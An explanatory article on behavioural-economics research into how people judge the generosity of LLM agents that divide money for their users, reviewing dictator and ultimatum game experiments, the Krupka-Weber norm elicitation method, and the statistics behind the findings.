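# How people judge the generosity of AI agents that divide money for a user

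## What is being judged, and how is it measured?

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks for a person, such as answering messages or booking travel, and some agents already on sale can spend their user's money. Most run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to respond to written requests. An agent with access to a payment account will sometimes have to decide how much of a sum to keep for its user and how much to leave to someone else, which the user used to decide alone.

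Suppose two strangers find a lost dog together. The owner sends £10 to one of them and asks her to share it as she thinks right, and she leaves the decision to her AI agent. If the agent keeps all £10 for her, the other finder has reason to feel cheated and may well blame her. If the agent sends him £9, she has reason to complain that it gave away her money when she hadn't asked it to. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in the UK and US about divisions like these and concluded that people want such an AI to be neither ungenerous nor too generous. Their evidence comes from two economic games and a rating task, all of which predate LLMs.

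### Two games about dividing money

In the dictator game, an allocator (the "dictator") receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to a recipient. The recipient cannot refuse the split or respond to it. An allocator who cares only about money gives nothing.

The ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982, adds a second move. A proposer offers a division and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, and a proposer who foresees this offers the smallest amount possible.

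*Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled the results of many experiments and found that allocators gave away 28.3% of the money on average, with 64% of them giving something. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) rechecked Engel's analysis and found it robust with one exception. Allocators give less when the rules also let them take money from the recipient, an effect the original analysis had missed. For the ultimatum game, a meta-analysis by Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004) found that proposers offered 40% of the money on average and responders rejected 16% of offers.

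A proposer in the ultimatum game who offers £4 out of £10 may be generous or may just be afraid of rejection, so the higher figure for ultimatum offers does not show that proposers are kinder than allocators in the dictator game. The dictator game measures generosity more cleanly because the recipient cannot reject the division. For the same reason, anyone who wants to know whether the recipient finds a division acceptable has to ask.

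### Predicting, approving and doing

One measure is how much people expect an allocator to give. Brañas-Garza, Rodríguez-Lara and Sánchez (2017), in *Humans expect generosity*, collected 255 guesses from 205 people in Spain and Mexico about how much an allocator had given out of 10 units. They paid for accuracy, in most sessions 5 euros for an exact guess and 1 euro for a guess that missed by one unit. Guesses differed little between people predicting what they were about to receive, people predicting a stranger's gift, and allocators predicting what other allocators gave. The equal split was the most common guess, and 60% of guesses were 4 or more. In most conditions only 10 to 15% of people predicted a gift of zero, and hardly anyone predicted more than 5. Brañas-Garza and colleagues write in their abstract that a majority expects the equal split, which slightly overstates the result, since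 the median guess was 4 in five of the six conditions.

The guesses matched real giving in four conditions. They were too high when the sum was large (200 pesos, enough for 25 beers at a local canteen) and when the allocator was absent from the room. Allocators gave less in those two conditions, and the guessers did not account for this.

A person can predict conduct without approving of it. Charness, Dimant and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *Experimental methods*, a review of ways to measure norms, by separating descriptive norms (what people commonly do) from injunctive norms (what members of a group commonly believe one ought to do). They also separate both from personal norms, the standards that someone holds for herself whatever the group thinks.

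Conduct, prediction and approval differ when a human allocator has 10 units to divide. Allocators give a little under 3 on average, the typical guess is that they will give 4, and people rate giving 5 as most appropriate. These figures come from different groups of people, so the exact gaps mean little, but the order is plausible because people give less than they approve of and others partly expect this. Conduct and prediction are also related, since half of the allocators whom Brañas-Garza and colleagues questioned had given exactly what they guessed another allocator would give.

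Niszczota and Antoniou measured only approval. Raters who give a low score to an AI that keeps £8 of £10 for its user may dislike the behaviour but still expect it of a machine. We also can't infer from the score how much they would have given away in the machine's place.

### The norm elicitation task

The task that Niszczota and Antoniou used comes from Krupka and Weber's 2013 paper, *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*. Krupka and Weber wanted to measure norms separately from behaviour, so that they could use the norms to predict behaviour. Economists had mostly inferred a norm from what people did and then used it to explain that same behaviour.

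A rater reads a short description of the game, without playing it, and then sees a table with a row for each possible action, from giving 0 to giving 10. For each row, the rater picks one of four answers: "very socially inappropriate", "somewhat socially inappropriate", "somewhat socially appropriate" or "very socially appropriate". The researchers code these as -1, -1/3, 1/3 and 1 and average them over all raters. They then draw one row at random and pay a bonus to everyone who gave the most common answer for that row. Krupka and Weber paid 5 or 10 dollars for a match, depending on the site. Niszczota and Antoniou offered £0.50 in their British experiment and the equivalent of £0.40 in their American one.

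Because of the bonus, a rater does better to mark the answer she expects most others to mark than to give her own opinion. If she privately thinks that an allocator may keep everything with a clear conscience, and marks that action as very appropriate, she earns no bonus unless most other raters do the same. The other raters have the same incentive. In principle they could match on any answer, for example by all ticking the leftmost box, because the bonus depends only on matching. Game theorists call this a pure coordination game. Thomas Schelling argued that people solve such games by looking for a focal point, an answer that stands out to everyone. Krupka and Weber assume that when raters are asked about social appropriateness and a shared view of it exists, that view is the focal point.

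The same reasoning explains the scale's unusual design. A neutral middle option would have been a focal point, attracting raters who were only trying to match. Raters could not have expressed degrees of appropriateness with fewer than four answers, and would have found it hard to match at all with many more.

Krupka and Weber had 107 people rate the choices in the ordinary dictator game. The equal split received a mean rating of 0.87, with 83% of raters calling it very appropriate, and giving nothing received -0.80. Ratings fell again above the equal split, to 0.57 for giving 6 and 0.18 for giving everything. The 0.18 reflects disagreement rather than mild approval, since 43% of raters called giving everything very appropriate and 26% called it very inappropriate. Krupka and Weber suggest in a footnote that some people think one can be "too generous", as with a gift that is too expensive.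 So some people seem uneasy about excessive giving even when a human gives away her own money.

Krupka and Weber also tested whether such ratings predict behaviour. They collected ratings for a "bully" version of the game, in which both players start with 5 dollars and the allocator may give or take, so the possible outcomes are the same as before. Ending up with 6 dollars against 4 scored 0.14 in the ordinary game, where it meant giving 4, and -0.09 in the bully version, where it meant taking 1. Raters also scored the other selfish outcomes lower in the bully version. Krupka and Weber therefore predicted that more people would choose the equal split in that version. When 106 other students played for real money, 17% chose the equal split in the ordinary game and 37% in the bully version, excluding the few who gave away more than half.

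Raters judged the equal split the most appropriate action in both versions. Behaviour changed because the ratings of the other actions changed, so Krupka and Weber treat the ratings of all the actions together as the norm. Niszczota and Antoniou use "norm" only for the action with the highest rating, and test the other ratings separately.

### Doubts about the task

Niszczota and Antoniou gave participants conflicting instructions. They told them to answer truthfully, "based on your opinions", but defined appropriate behaviour as what "most people agree" is correct or ethical, and offered money for matching the most common answer. Someone could easily lose track of which question to answer, and many people do. In *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025) repeated the ordinary and bully games with a representative US sample of 751 people and added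 a comprehension question. Nearly half of those doing the Krupka-Weber task got the comprehension question wrong on the first try, compared with fewer than one in ten of those who gave their own evaluation.

The confusion changes people's answers surprisingly little. Of the 22 mean ratings that Huffman and colleagues could compare with the 2013 originals, only 3 differed significantly. König-Kersting (2024), in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, varied how prominent the payment for matching others' answers was for over 1,200 online participants and got the same pattern of answers each time. An earlier version of that paper, König-Kersting (2021), also reports that people who had misunderstood the task or the payment gave sensible answers.

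The payment itself also seems to matter little. Huffman and colleagues found no significant difference between paid and unpaid ratings. *Incentivizing social norm elicitation* (2026) is the largest test, with three studies and 5,114 participants. It found that payment modestly improves the quality of answers and helps most when raters have a self-serving reason to answer inaccurately.

If people give the same ratings without the bonus, the ratings look more reliable. But the bonus then cannot be what turns private opinion into a shared norm, which is a problem for the theory behind the method. König-Kersting found that asking people directly for their own view, or for their guess about other people's views, gave qualitatively identical results. The most likely explanation is that nearly everyone's own view of the dictator game matches the common view, so the questions get the same answers.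 Charness and colleagues point out that most of the robustness tests used this one game, where the norm is strong. They expect the method to do worse where no norm exists or where several compete. An average rating can then hide a split between two groups, as it does for giving everything away. It is unclear whether people share a settled view of what an AI delegate should do with £10 when it decides for its user.

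The paid Krupka-Weber task probably understates differences in how people judge allocators. Huffman and colleagues compared ratings of giving and taking when the allocator ends up with more than half. On a scale from -1 to 1, the gap was about 0.22 in the paid task and about 0.43 when people gave their personal evaluations. They explain that people are unsure what others will guess, so they fall back on safe answers, such as judging by the payoffs alone. If the same thing happens when raters compare a human allocator with an AI one, the task will understate that difference too. Asking for personal evaluations has a different risk, because without payment people may give the answer that makes them look good.

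Two other concerns, about who gives the ratings and how they are coded, have turned out smaller. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, collected ratings from allocators, recipients and disinterested third parties and found no difference between the groups. This matters here because Niszczota and Antoniou's raters were all bystanders. The coding treats the step from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" as the same size as the other steps, which may not be true. Niszczota and Antoniou mostly avoid this problem by using tests that depend only on the order of the answers, though the differences in means they report depend on the spacing.

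### What breaking a norm costs

Ratings describe what people approve of. To get from there to conduct, economists add a cost of breaking the norm to a person's utility, the score that the person tries to make as high as possible. Niszczota and Antoniou take their version from Fehr and Schurtenberger (2018), in *Normative Foundations of Human Cooperation*, who wrote it for cooperation in groups:

u = x − g(c − c∗)² if c is below c∗

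u = x if c is at or above c∗

Here x is the money the person ends up with, c is how much she contributes or gives, c∗ is the norm, and g is how much she minds falling short of it. Because the formula squares the shortfall, missing the norm by £4 hurts sixteen times as much as missing it by £1.

Suppose an allocator has £10, the norm is to give £5, and g = 0.25. If she gives nothing, she keeps £10, but falling £5 short of the norm lowers her utility by 0.25 × 5² = 6.25, to 3.75. If she splits the money equally, she meets the norm and her utility is 5. Her best choice is to give £3, because she keeps £7 and the £2 shortfall lowers her utility by only 1, to 6. The table lists her options alongside the ratings that Krupka and Weber collected for a human allocator with $10.

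| Given | Kept | Norm cost | Utility | Mean appropriateness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6.25 | 3.75 | -0.80 |
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 | 5.00 | -0.64 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.25 | 5.75 | -0.44 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.00 | 6.00 | -0.16 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.25 | 5.75 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5.00 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 4.00 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

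The formula fits the lower half of the table well. It explains how someone can believe in the equal split and still give £3. It also allows for differences between people. If gifts are in whole pounds, an allocator gives nothing when g is below one ninth and the full £5 when g is above 1.

In the upper half, the norm cost is zero in every row, while the ratings fall from 0.87 to 0.18. Giving £8 is a poor choice in this formula only because it leaves the giver with £2. Fehr and Schurtenberger define c∗ as the smallest contribution consistent with the norm, and they assume "for simplicity" that going above it brings no psychological cost or benefit. That is reasonable for cooperation in groups, where the problem is people who contribute too little. But it means that the formula cannot represent "too generous", which is half of what Niszczota and Antoniou conclude about AI.

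Krupka and Weber's formula calculates an action's utility by adding the value of the money to the action's appropriateness rating, with weights estimated from real choices. A lower rating therefore reduces utility whether the allocator gives less or more than an equal split. By their estimates, an allocator would give up 5.66 dollars to take a very appropriate action instead of a very inappropriate one. With the same weights, the drop in rating from 0.87 for giving 5 dollars to 0.32 for giving 8 lowers utility about as much as losing 1.56 dollars, in addition to the extra 3 dollars given away.

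## How do people rate an AI that divides money when no one can refuse?

In September 2025, Niszczota and Antoniou adapted Krupka and Weber's description of the dictator game, changing the dollars to pounds and adding an LLM version. In the ordinary version, Participant A divides £10 with a stranger, Participant B. In the LLM version, Participant A has delegated the task to an LLM, which decides how much B gets. Raters judged the eleven possible gifts, from £0 to £10, on the four-point appropriateness scale. Each rater saw only one version, so any comparison between the human and the LLM is between two groups of raters.

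The versions differ in more than who decides. The human allocator divides her own money while the LLM divides on someone else's behalf, and no group rated a human delegate. The LLM version also credited the £10 to the LLM and didn't indicate what A had told it to do. So if people rate the LLM lower, we can't tell which part of this arrangement they mind.

Niszczota and Antoniou registered three hypotheses in advance. One was about whether the gift people rated highest would be the same for a human and an LLM. Another was about whether the LLM's gifts would get lower ratings overall. The last was about whether the gap between human and LLM ratings would differ between low splits, which give the other person £0 to £4, and high splits, which give £6 to £10. All their tests were two-sided, so they could also detect an effect opposite to the one they expected.

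### The raters

Niszczota and Antoniou recruited 1,160 people in the UK through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and paid each of them £0.75 on top of the possible £0.50 bonus. They describe the sample as representative. According to Prolific's *What is my target population*, the site matches representative samples to the population by age, sex and ethnicity, but not by income, education or attitudes to technology.

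That could matter for a study about AI. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* compared US respondents from Prolific with respondents from panels that also match the population on region, education and income, and concluded that the Prolific answers may be inaccurate for some questions. An unusual sample could make the gap between the two groups larger or smaller than it would be in the whole country, but it would not create the gap, because the same kind of people rated both versions.

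These raters knew AI fairly well but didn't trust it much. About 55% used it at least a few days a week. When Niszczota and Antoniou asked how much they trusted LLMs to make accurate decisions, 54% said they trusted them less than humans, and another 9% said they didn't trust them at all. Only 4% had played the dictator game before.

Niszczota and Antoniou registered a plan to exclude anyone who failed either of two attention checks, but they used only the one that asked how much money there was to divide. Seven people failed it, leaving 1,153 participants. They dropped the other check because a substantial portion of the sample failed it, probably through no fault of their own. It asked "Who was Participant A (the decision-maker)" and offered "Human" and "LLM" as answers. In the LLM version, Participant A was the human who had delegated the decision and the LLM was the decision-maker, so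 a careful reader could reasonably choose either answer.

Niszczota and Antoniou dropped one of the two checks after seeing the data, but this didn't rescue their result. They also report the analysis with both checks applied, and the conclusions are the same.

### The ratings

Niszczota and Antoniou graph the mean ratings and give numbers only for the differences between the groups, so the means in the table below are reconstructed. Each mean in the human column is a sum of coefficients from a regression in their supplementary materials, and each mean in the LLM column is the human mean adjusted by the reported difference. Rounding could make an entry wrong by about 0.01.

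| Given to the other person | Human allocator | LLM allocator | Reported difference | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | -0.75 | -0.85 | -0.100 | below .001 |
| £1 | -0.62 | -0.75 | -0.131 | below .001 |
| £2 | -0.42 | -0.59 | -0.171 | below .001 |
| £3 | -0.15 | -0.33 | -0.182 | below .001 |
| £4 | 0.18 | -0.03 | -0.209 | below .001 |
| £5 | 0.78 | 0.58 | -0.196 | below .001 |
| £6 | 0.52 | 0.40 | -0.124 | below .001 |
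| £7 | 0.37 | 0.27 | -0.101 | .03 |
| £8 | 0.24 | 0.18 | -0.063 | .34 |
| £9 | 0.17 | 0.13 | -0.045 | .34 |
| £10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | +0.074 | .34 |

The entry for a gift of £0 corrects a misprint in Niszczota and Antoniou's table, which gives the difference as -0.010 instead of -0.100. The table's confidence interval, from -0.152 to -0.049, doesn't contain -0.010, and its midpoint is -0.100. Their regression also gives 0.100 for the same comparison.

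The human column is a useful check on the results, and it suggests that the British raters read the table and had views about it. At each of the eleven gifts, their average rating is within 0.09 of the one Krupka and Weber collected from American students more than a decade earlier. Online raters don't always give such clear answers. In König-Kersting's sample from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another site for paid online tasks, the averages ran only from -0.10 to 0.56, whereas other studies typically find a range from about -0.80 to 0.90.

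When a person with £10 gives a stranger £4 and keeps £6, the mean rating is 0.18, about halfway between zero and "somewhat socially appropriate". When an LLM makes the same gift on the person's behalf, the mean is -0.03. The scale has no neutral answer, so a mean near zero means that ratings leaning towards approval and disapproval roughly cancelled out. One step on the scale is two thirds of a point, so the drop of 0.21 is equivalent to about 31 of every 100 raters marking the LLM one step lower than the human.

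This is also the only gift at which the average rating is positive for the human but negative for the LLM. The human keeps slightly more than half of the money, and the LLM keeps the same amount for its user. The smallest gift with a positive average rating is £4 for the human and £5 for the LLM.

Still, the size of the gift affects ratings far more than who chose it. Increasing the gift from £0 to £5 raises the human's rating by 1.53, about seven times the largest gap between the human and the LLM. The true gap may be somewhat wider than the one in the table, since the Krupka-Weber task probably understates such differences.

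### The equal split still comes first

Raters in both groups gave the £5 gift their highest average rating. Niszczota and Antoniou tested whether this could be luck using a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many new samples drawn at random from the actual raters, sometimes including the same person more than once. The difference between the best-rated gifts for a human and an LLM had a 95% interval from 0 to 0, so the best-rated gift was the same for both in nearly every sample.

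So delegating to an LLM does not change the norm, as Niszczota and Antoniou use the word. This is unsurprising given the table, where the £5 gift is rated above £6, the next highest, by about 0.26 for the human and just under 0.2 for the LLM. The result rules out some simple ideas about what people want from an AI delegate. The peak in ratings should have moved towards £0 if raters had thought that an agent's job is to get as much as possible for its user, or towards £10 if they had thought that a machine has no needs and should hand the money over.

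### Lower ratings overall

Niszczota and Antoniou then compared all the ratings at once, using a version of the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. The test ranks all the ratings from lowest to highest and checks whether one group's ratings rank lower than would be expected by chance. Each rater gave 11 ratings, and a harsh rater tends to be harsh in all of them, so the test has to treat the 11 as a cluster rather than as independent opinions.

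The LLM did worse, as indicated by the negative z-score (z = -10.37, p < .001). A z-score measures how far a result is from the average expected by chance, and a score above about 2 or below about -2 is usually considered significant.

A value of 10.37 looks too high, though. If we average each rater's 11 answers and compare the two groups on those averages, the mean gap is 0.11. The variances that Niszczota and Antoniou report for their regression (0.12 between raters and 0.26 within a rater's answers) imply a standard error of about 0.02, so z is around 5. The published test may not have fully allowed for the clustering of answers by rater. The conclusion still holds, because chance would hardly ever produce a z of 5, but the evidence is less strong than the published figure suggests.

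Niszczota and Antoniou also tested each of the eleven gifts separately. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no real effect, so with eleven independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 43%. They corrected for this with the Holm-Bonferroni method, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by 11, the next with 0.05 divided by 10, and so on. Once a p-value misses its threshold, that result and all the remaining ones count as not significant.

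Eight of the eleven gifts passed, from £0 up to £7, and in all eight the LLM had the lower rating. The gifts of £8, £9 and £10 did not pass. (They share a corrected p-value of .34 because the correction never lets a larger p-value end up below a smaller one.)

People judged the LLM more harshly when it kept most of the money for its user, split it equally, or gave away slightly more than half. The difference faded out only when the split was very generous.

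### Low splits and high splits

A p-value does not measure how big a difference is. In *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests*, Fiel Peres gives the example of a difference in blood sugar that isn't significant with 10 people per group (p = .278) but is with 50 (p = .014), although the difference is the same size. With more than 1,100 raters, even a small gap can easily be significant, so Niszczota and Antoniou measured the size of the gap separately, with a statistic called Cliff's delta.

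Cliff's delta compares every rater in the LLM group with every rater in the human group. It is the share of pairs in which the rater from the LLM group gave the higher rating, minus the share in which that rater gave the lower one. Ties count toward neither share. Delta ranges from -1, when every LLM rating is below every human one, to 1, when every LLM rating is above every human one. A delta of 0 means that neither group tends to rate higher.

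For the £4 gift, if the two groups were the same size, there were about 332,000 ways to pair a rater from one group with a rater from the other. Niszczota and Antoniou report a rank-sum statistic of 200,318, which is the number of pairs in which the human allocator was rated higher, plus half of the ties. That is about 60% of all pairs. Fiel Peres converts this share to delta by doubling it and subtracting 1, which gives a gap of 0.21 in the human's favour, or a delta of -0.21 from the LLM's side.

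Delta was -0.163 across the low splits and -0.047 across the high splits, a difference of 0.116 (95% interval 0.048 to 0.183). Niszczota and Antoniou calculated the interval from 10,000 bootstrap samples, resampling people rather than single ratings. Since the interval excludes zero, they conclude that an LLM loses more approval for low splits than for high ones. The deltas barely changed when both attention checks were applied, at -0.161 and -0.041.

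These effects are modest. Meissel and Yao (2024), in *Using Cliff's Delta as a Non-Parametric Effect Size Measure*, call a delta negligible below 0.15, small from 0.15 and medium from 0.33. By that standard, the penalty for low splits barely counts as small. They add that such labels are rules of thumb, and Fiel Peres lists thresholds in which "small" starts at 0.11. The coin-toss version is probably more helpful. In it, the human allocator wins 58% of the random pairings for low splits and 52% for high ones.

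### The equal split loses as much as the selfish ones

People marked the LLM down about as much for dividing the money fairly as for keeping most of it. The rating for the £5 gift, which the comparison of low and high splits leaves out, fell by 0.20, more than for any other gift except £4. Its Cliff's delta, calculated from the reported test in the same way, is about -0.17, slightly more negative than the average for the low splits.

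This makes it hard to read the result as a dislike of stingy machines. Niszczota and Antoniou write that the ratings tilt expectations "towards higher, more equitable offers". That is true when we compare the low gifts with the high ones, but not when we compare them with the equal split (£5), which most raters think an allocator should choose. Raising the gift from £4 to £5 improves the human's rating by 0.60 and the LLM's by 0.61, and raising it from £3 to £5 improves them by 0.93 and about 0.92. Raising it from nothing to £5 improves the human's rating by 1.53 but the LLM's by only 1.43.

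The last of these figures may understate the penalty for an LLM that gives nothing. A human who gives nothing already scores -0.75 on a scale that ends at -1, so an LLM that does the same has little room to score lower. At £3 and £4 there is plenty of room, and the distance to the equal split is still the same for the human and the LLM.

In Krupka and Weber's "bully" version, ratings of the low splits fell by 0.10 to 0.23, close to the drop of 0.10 to 0.21 for the LLM. The equal split kept its high rating (0.93) in the bully version, which made it more attractive relative to the low splits, but with the LLM its rating fell too. By Krupka and Weber's logic, someone choosing the LLM's gift would therefore have almost no extra reason to raise it from £3 to £5.

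An LLM chose both the low splits and the equal split. If people were generally uneasy about letting a machine make this kind of decision, they would rate every split lower, however much the machine gave. That fits the lower half and middle of the table well, but not the top end.

### Giving everything away

The LLM was rated slightly higher than the human for giving away all £10 (0.20 against 0.13), but the difference isn't significant after the correction for multiple tests. Niszczota and Antoniou also ran a regression as a further check. It gave a p-value of .041 when taken alone, which wouldn't survive the correction either. We can still be confident that the penalty has gone by this point, with the LLM rated no worse than the human even though it has left its user with nothing.

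Niszczota and Antoniou also counted how many people gave each gift their highest rating. Roughly 40% did so for the equal split, whether the allocator was a human or an LLM, but nearly twice as many did so for the £10 gift when the allocator was an LLM as when it was a human. "Highest rating" presumably means the highest that each person gave, not the answer "very socially appropriate", because the human's equal split had a mean rating of 0.78, which is possible only if at least two thirds of raters chose that answer.

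If so, the near-doubling may reflect less enthusiasm for the £10 gift than it seems to. Someone who rates the LLM's equal split one step lower can end up with the £10 gift as her favourite even if her rating of the gift hasn't changed. Others may think that a machine has no use for money and should pass it on. The averages can't separate these two groups.

Raters also disagreed a lot here, which the averages don't show. Niszczota and Antoniou used Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare the human group's answers with the LLM group's, and found a larger gap between the groups for low gifts. They cite this as evidence that raters disagreed more about selfish splits than about generous ones, but the statistic doesn't measure disagreement within a group.

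The confidence intervals show how much raters disagree, because they get wider as answers spread out. They imply that the standard deviation of the ratings is between 0.45 and 0.51 for every gift up to £5, then climbs steadily to about 0.86 for the £10 gift. It would be 1 if half of the raters had picked "very appropriate" and the other half "very inappropriate". So raters agree fairly well about an allocator who keeps too much, but disagree strongly about one who gives everything away. Krupka and Weber saw the same pattern with human allocators.

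Raters were divided over the LLM's £10 gift. Many thought an agent should not do this with its user's money and many thought it admirable, so the mean of 0.20 does not reflect mild approval from most people. But the ratings don't suggest that people hold an LLM to a stricter limit on generosity than a human. The gap between the ratings for the equal split and the £10 gift was 0.65 for the human and only 0.38 for the LLM, so raters were, if anything, more relaxed about an LLM that gave too much. Niszczota and Antoniou's conclusion that an LLM should not be "too generous" therefore has to rest on their other experiment, in which the recipient could refuse the offer.

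## Where does the objection to an over-generous AI come from?

Niszczota and Antoniou ran their second experiment in October 2025, using the ultimatum game. They recruited a representative American sample of 1,548 people through Prolific and excluded 43 who failed the attention check, leaving 1,505. These raters were a little friendlier to AI than the British ones. About 66% used AI at least a few days a week, and 56% trusted LLMs less than humans or not at all.

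Each rater read one of three versions of the game, with about 500 raters per version. In the ordinary version, one person (Participant A) proposes how to divide $10 and another person (Participant B) responds. In the LLM-proposer version, A delegates the proposal to an LLM and B is still a person. In the LLM-responder version, A is a person and B delegates the response to an LLM.

### People rated the refusal, not the offer

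In all three versions, raters saw the eleven possible offers, from $0 to $10, and rated how appropriate it would be for the responder to reject each one. They did not rate the offers themselves. So in the LLM-proposer version, raters were judging the human responder's conduct, and the LLM mattered only as the source of the offer. Raters who objected to an LLM offering $8 of its user's $10 could show it only by rating it more appropriate for the responder to reject the $8.

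Turning down the offer would cost B the $8 and A the remaining $2, and every row of the table showed how much each player would lose.

Niszczota and Antoniou predicted that people would find it more appropriate to reject an offer from an LLM than the same offer from a human, and that they would give an LLM less freedom than a human to reject offers. They expected both differences to be larger for low offers. They reasoned that people see machines as tools that should serve their users and leave punishing unfairness to moral agents. The results supported only one of these four predictions, that people would find it more appropriate overall to reject an offer from an LLM.

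People may not share a view about when a responder should reject an offer. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Norms Make Preferences Social*, used the Krupka-Weber task at Maastricht University to collect ratings for several games, including an ultimatum game over €16. Raters judged different minimum offers that a responder might insist on. A minimum of €4 scored best, but every minimum up to the equal split of €8 scored about the same. Niszczota and Antoniou tested which gifts people considered best in the dictator game, but they cite this lack of a clear norm as their reason for not doing the same with responses in the ultimatum game.

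Someone asked to name a minimum also can't report that an offer is too high, for example that they would accept €8 but refuse €14. Niszczota and Antoniou's raters could, because they judged each offer separately. But their data also show that the norm is weak. In the comparison of human and LLM proposers, the size of the offer and the type of proposer together explain 23% of the variation in ratings, compared with 36% for the dictator game.

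### When an LLM makes the offer

The table shows how appropriate raters found it to reject each offer. The means are reconstructed, as they were for the first experiment. The differences and p-values compare an LLM proposer with a human one.

| Offer | Human proposer, human responder | LLM proposer, human responder | Reported difference | Corrected p-value | Human proposer, LLM responder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
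| $0 | 0.48 | 0.39 | -0.086 | .111 | 0.37 |
| $1 | 0.41 | 0.34 | -0.072 | .339 | 0.33 |
| $2 | 0.32 | 0.28 | -0.036 | .932 | 0.23 |
| $3 | 0.17 | 0.18 | +0.013 | .932 | 0.11 |
| $4 | -0.02 | 0.06 | +0.082 | .093 | -0.01 |
| $5 | -0.36 | -0.30 | +0.064 | .339 | -0.31 |
| $6 | -0.47 | -0.35 | +0.118 | .026 | -0.42 |
| $7 | -0.51 | -0.39 | +0.119 | .020 | -0.50 |
| $8 | -0.56 | -0.41 | +0.150 | .004 | -0.54 |
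| $9 | -0.59 | -0.42 | +0.168 | .003 | -0.59 |
| $10 | -0.58 | -0.41 | +0.169 | .003 | -0.59 |

When both players are human, people mildly approve of rejecting very low offers and disapprove of rejecting an equal split or more. Approval turns to disapproval at about $4. Even rejecting an offer of $0, which costs the responder nothing, scores only 0.48.

Across all eleven offers, raters found rejection more appropriate when the proposer was an LLM (z = 5.00, p < .001). That z-score is probably too high, like the one in the first experiment. The same recalculation gives a gap of about 0.06 and a z nearer 2.5. The overall figure also combines a slight fall at the lowest offers with a rise at the higher ones, so the separate rows are more informative.

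For all five offers above the equal split, rejection scored 0.12 to 0.17 higher when an LLM had made the offer. These differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests, while none of the differences for offers below the equal split did. The same people rated all five high offers, so the five findings are not independent, but the average gap would be more than three standard errors from zero even if the five ratings were perfectly correlated. Cliff's delta was 0.109 for high offers and -0.012 for low ones, a difference of 0.121 (95% interval 0.037 to 0.204). The pattern remained when Niszczota and Antoniou excluded people who had ticked the same answer in every row.

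The absolute ratings matter as much as the gaps. Raters gave the rejection of an $8 offer an average score of -0.56 when a human had made the offer and -0.41 when an LLM had. Both scores are worse than "somewhat socially inappropriate" (-0.33). The gap of 0.15 is equivalent to about 22 of every 100 raters moving one step up the scale, and the delta for high offers is negligible by Meissel and Yao's standard.

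In the ratings, people still think that a responder should accept an $8 offer from an LLM, but they are a bit more forgiving of one who rejects it than when a human makes the offer. This is weaker than Niszczota and Antoniou's claim that people think high offers should be punished more harshly when an LLM makes them.

### When an LLM answers the offer

In the LLM-responder version, raters judged the LLM's conduct. Niszczota and Antoniou had expected them to disapprove of an LLM that punishes people, but its ratings did not differ significantly from a human responder's (z = -1.37, p = .171). After the correction, they did not differ significantly for any single offer either, and the gap was not significantly different between low and high offers. An LLM that rejected $2 for its user scored 0.23, while a person who rejected $2 for himself scored 0.32.

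People may still judge an LLM's refusals slightly differently from a human's. For offers of $0 to $3, the LLM's refusals scored 0.06 to 0.11 lower, in the direction Niszczota and Antoniou had predicted. They chose the sample size to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, or roughly 0.2 on this scale, so they could easily have missed a small objection. A large objection is unlikely, because even for the $0 offer, where the gap was widest, the 95% interval ends at -0.20, less than a third of a step on the rating scale.

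So Niszczota and Antoniou have reasonable grounds for concluding that people don't object to an AI enforcing fairness on its user's behalf. Raters approved only mildly, but their approval of a human who did the same was also mild. The result is still notable because enforcement costs the user money. An agent that rejects $2 to punish a stingy stranger gives up $2 its user could have had.

### From two experiments to one norm

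Niszczota and Antoniou combine results from two games to conclude that an LLM should be "neither ungenerous nor too generous". In the dictator game, where the LLM alone decides the split, raters rated it lower for keeping most of the money. In the ultimatum game, raters were more forgiving of someone who refused a generous offer from an LLM. Niszczota and Antoniou's explanation is that people don't like to profit from an offer that is unfair to the LLM's user, such as an offer of $8 that leaves the user with only $2.

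Raters disliked the LLM's low offers in the dictator game, but those offers didn't make rejection seem any more appropriate in the ultimatum game. To explain this, the researchers suggest that people dislike the machine's stinginess but don't want to punish the person who delegated the decision to it.

HAI Lab, a research group at Poznań University of Economics and Business, lists the paper as since published in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*. The new title is about whether people "apply different norms" to humans and LLMs. This wording is closer to what the raters were asked than the old title's "expect different behavior".

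Niszczota and Antoniou proposed the explanation about fairness to the user after seeing the results. They had predicted that the extra licence to reject would be greatest for low offers, but they found it only for high ones. The failed prediction doesn't make the finding a fluke, since they used two-sided tests and the gap appears in five neighbouring rows. But they did not ask raters for their reasons, so the only evidence for the explanation is how well it fits the ratings.

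### Refusing the money doesn't help the user

Niszczota and Antoniou attribute the ratings of low offers to a wish to spare the user, and the ratings of high offers to sympathy with the user. The second explanation fits awkwardly, because the user gets $2 if the responder accepts the LLM's offer of $8 and nothing if the responder rejects it. Someone who sympathised with the user and thought it through would want the responder to accept.

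Raters may have been partly concerned for the user. The gap in ratings between LLM and human proposers grows from 0.12 at $6 to 0.17 at $10, while the amount the user would lose through a rejection shrinks from $4 to nothing. Raters would produce this pattern if they weighed that loss, but also if they ignored it and minded large giveaways more than small ones.

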